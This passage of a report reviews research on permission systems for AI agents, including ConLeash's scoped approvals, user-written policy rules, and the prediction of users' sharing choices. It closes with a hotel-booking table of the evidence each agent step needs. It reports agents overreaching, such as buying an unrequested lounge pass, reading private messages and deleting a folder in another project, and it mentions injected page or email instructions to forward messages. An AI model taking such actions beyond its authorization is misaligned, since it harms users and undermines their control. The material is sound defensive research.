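An "Always allow" button normally covers a whole tool, so a user who allows one file search also allows searches of every other folder. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that extends an approval only to actions with the same or narrower reach. It describes each action by four properties:

- where the data comes from
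- where the data goes
- whether the data is sensitive
- what the action does, such as read, write or delete

ConLeash puts the possible values of each property in order. A single file is narrower than its folder, for example, and the folder is narrower than the whole disk. Mathematicians call this kind of ordered structure a lattice. ConLeash allows a new action without asking only if it fits within an approved one on all four properties:

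source ⊑ approved source, destination ⊑ approved destination, sensitivity ⊆ approved sensitivity, and effects ⊆ approved effects

Here ⊑ means "the same as or narrower than", and ⊆ means "included in".

Suppose a user lets the agent search a folder of sales documents. ConLeash then permits other searches in that folder. If the agent tries to search the user's home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again because that directory is broader than the approved folder. The prompt offers a few choices, some broader than others, and the user's answer becomes a new rule.

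Users can also state prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files outside the project to external recipients. Like Hossain and colleagues' monitor, ConLeash tracks data when the agent copies or compresses a file, so if the agent tried to email a compressed copy, ConLeash would block it without asking the user.

#### What people did with it

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people. In a questionnaire beforehand, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary tool-wide permissions. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash permitted 41.9% of tool calls by reusing earlier approvals.

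So people readily accepted limited permissions and were prompted less often as a result. Some may have picked a scope just to dismiss the prompt, but a narrow permission granted carelessly does less harm than a broad one. The sample was 16 people recruited through university departments and LinkedIn, which is weak evidence of how most users would behave.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, because it checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether it exceeds an earlier approval. The researchers labelled the sessions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours their system, and many of the 291 actions may have been harmless. But some could matter a great deal, as when an agent with permission to work in one project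 deleted a folder in another.

ConLeash uses a language model to describe each action before ordinary software applies the rules, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision even if the software applies the rules correctly. Describing an action takes 4.7 seconds, although the developers expect to avoid most of the delay by preparing descriptions in advance. The rule language can't express time limits such as "allow for today", so permission to read the hotel's emails would last beyond the stay unless the user remembered to remove it.

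### Rules written before the agent starts

A user could also decide all permissions in advance, when no task is waiting and there is no prompt to dismiss. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

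One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer sent to them. The third group wrote four rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
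|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't clearly save time. Compared with approving each action, they saved an estimated 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The few seconds spent writing rules would matter less over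 weeks of use.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because the participant approved them when asked. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know what "never" would block when they wrote the rule, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

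It is less clear why people with rules approved more of what they saw. They may have felt their rules had already handled the risky actions, but the experiment did not test this. The automatic reviewer's results suggest the same weakness in users' final decisions. The reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to users, who still approved 46% of them.

Yan defines overreach as anything the task did not require, even if the user would welcome it. One such action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 people with rules who saw that request approved it, and they may well have been glad of the help. Yan also assigned the last participants only to the group with rules, to even out the numbers, so assignment was not entirely random across the full sample. The result was similar among the first 94 participants, who were randomly assigned.

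Written rules are easy to inspect, and software can apply an "allow" or "never" rule the same way every time. But they can become outdated. If the user allows emails to Ana's work address and she later changes jobs, the agent could keep sending booking details to her old employer. The user would have to remember the rule to correct it.

### Predicting what the user would say

A system that learns from past decisions can adapt as the user's habits change. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people 20 questions each about sharing data with an agent's tools. They then built a model to predict the answers. It used a language model to generalize from the person's own earlier decisions, and also drew on the decisions of people who had answered similarly.

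The predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, but this left many cases undecided. For people with no recorded history, accuracy was 66.9%. A history of one to four requests improved this by 10.8%, so the system would not need to question a new user for long.

Tasks often need several pieces of data, and each one adds a chance of error. If a booking needs five permissions and each prediction has an independent 85.1% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 45% of the time (0.851⁵). Some errors would be harmless, such as an unnecessary question about the user's preferred language. Others could lead the agent to send a passport number to a site that doesn't need it.

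A model that correctly predicts what a user would allow can also repeat the user's bad decisions. Wu and colleagues found that 90% of participants gave more data than the task required in at least 15.4% of requests. When participants wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on such answers learns to overshare on the user's behalf. It would also learn from approvals that people gave out of fatigue, and could repeat them without showing a prompt that might make the user reconsider.

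People's answers also depended on the subject. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Prediction therefore seems most useful for low-risk data, where people are consistent and mistakes do little harm. A system could use prediction to fill in a preference for a quiet room, but should ask before sharing a passport scan.

### Effort, precision and enforcement

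Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems and found none that fully combined three desirable qualities: low effort for the user, rules written in a formal language that leaves no room for interpretation, and deterministic enforcement, so that the same action always gets the same result. Twelve proposals aimed for low effort, eleven had formal rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement. Among the low-effort systems, five also emphasized deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules.

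AC4A and PRUDENTIA came close. AC4A lets people write permissions in plain language but has no fully worked-out formal rules. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and predictable enforcement but asks the user often. Michael and Roesner count asking the user as deterministic because the system always follows the answer, although a tired user may answer the same question differently an hour later.

None of the proposals included a proof that its enforcement code works correctly, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. The five commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions, but they tended either to ask for permission constantly or to rely on a language model that users could barely control.

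PAuth and ConLeash, which were not in the survey, arguably come closer to combining the three qualities. The user writes ordinary sentences, and conventional software makes the final decision from formal rules. But in both, a language model has to turn words or actions into those rules, and the software will enforce any mistakes the model makes. Showing the user the finished rule in plain language would expose some of these mistakes, but the user would have to read it.

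### What each step of the hotel booking should require

For most steps of the hotel booking, the agent doesn't need to ask. It can rely on the request if the request settles the question, and on a written rule if the rule is specific and still in force. An automatic reviewer is useful as an extra check that can stop an action, but its approval should not substitute for evidence that the user authorized a payment. The agent should predict what the user wants only for details that the user can easily correct.

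The evidence of permission should be stronger when a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo. It should also come from a source an attacker can't write to, which excludes the hotel's page and its reviews.

| Action | Evidence the agent should have | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read the hotel page | The user's words "this tab" | Ask which page the user means |
| Open other pages to compare rooms | A clear connection to the task, within Chrome's origin sets or a similar limit | Do without the page |
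| Fill in a preference, such as a quiet room | The user's past choices, shown on the form for correction | Leave it blank |
| Enter a passport number | The user's approval for this hotel and this booking | Ask, and explain why the hotel wants it |
| Choose the rate | The user's choice, or a rule such as "refundable only, up to €300" | Show the rates side by side |
| Pay | Approval of a preview bound to the exact details, or a payment mandate signed in advance that covers the cancellation terms | Do not pay |
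| Find the confirmation in the mailbox | The request to send it, limited to new messages from the hotel | Ask the user to pick the message |
| Open the voucher link | A record that the link came unaltered from the hotel's email and leads to the site where the user booked | Show where the link came from and ask |
| Email Ana the confirmation | The request, plus an address the user picked from the address book | Ask the user to pick the address |
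| Attach anything else to Ana's email | Approval of a preview that lists the attachment and its sources | Send only the confirmation |
| Cancel or change the booking | A new request from the user | Leave the booking as it is |
| Forward other messages because a page or email says so | None, since the instruction did not come from the user | Block it and tell the user |
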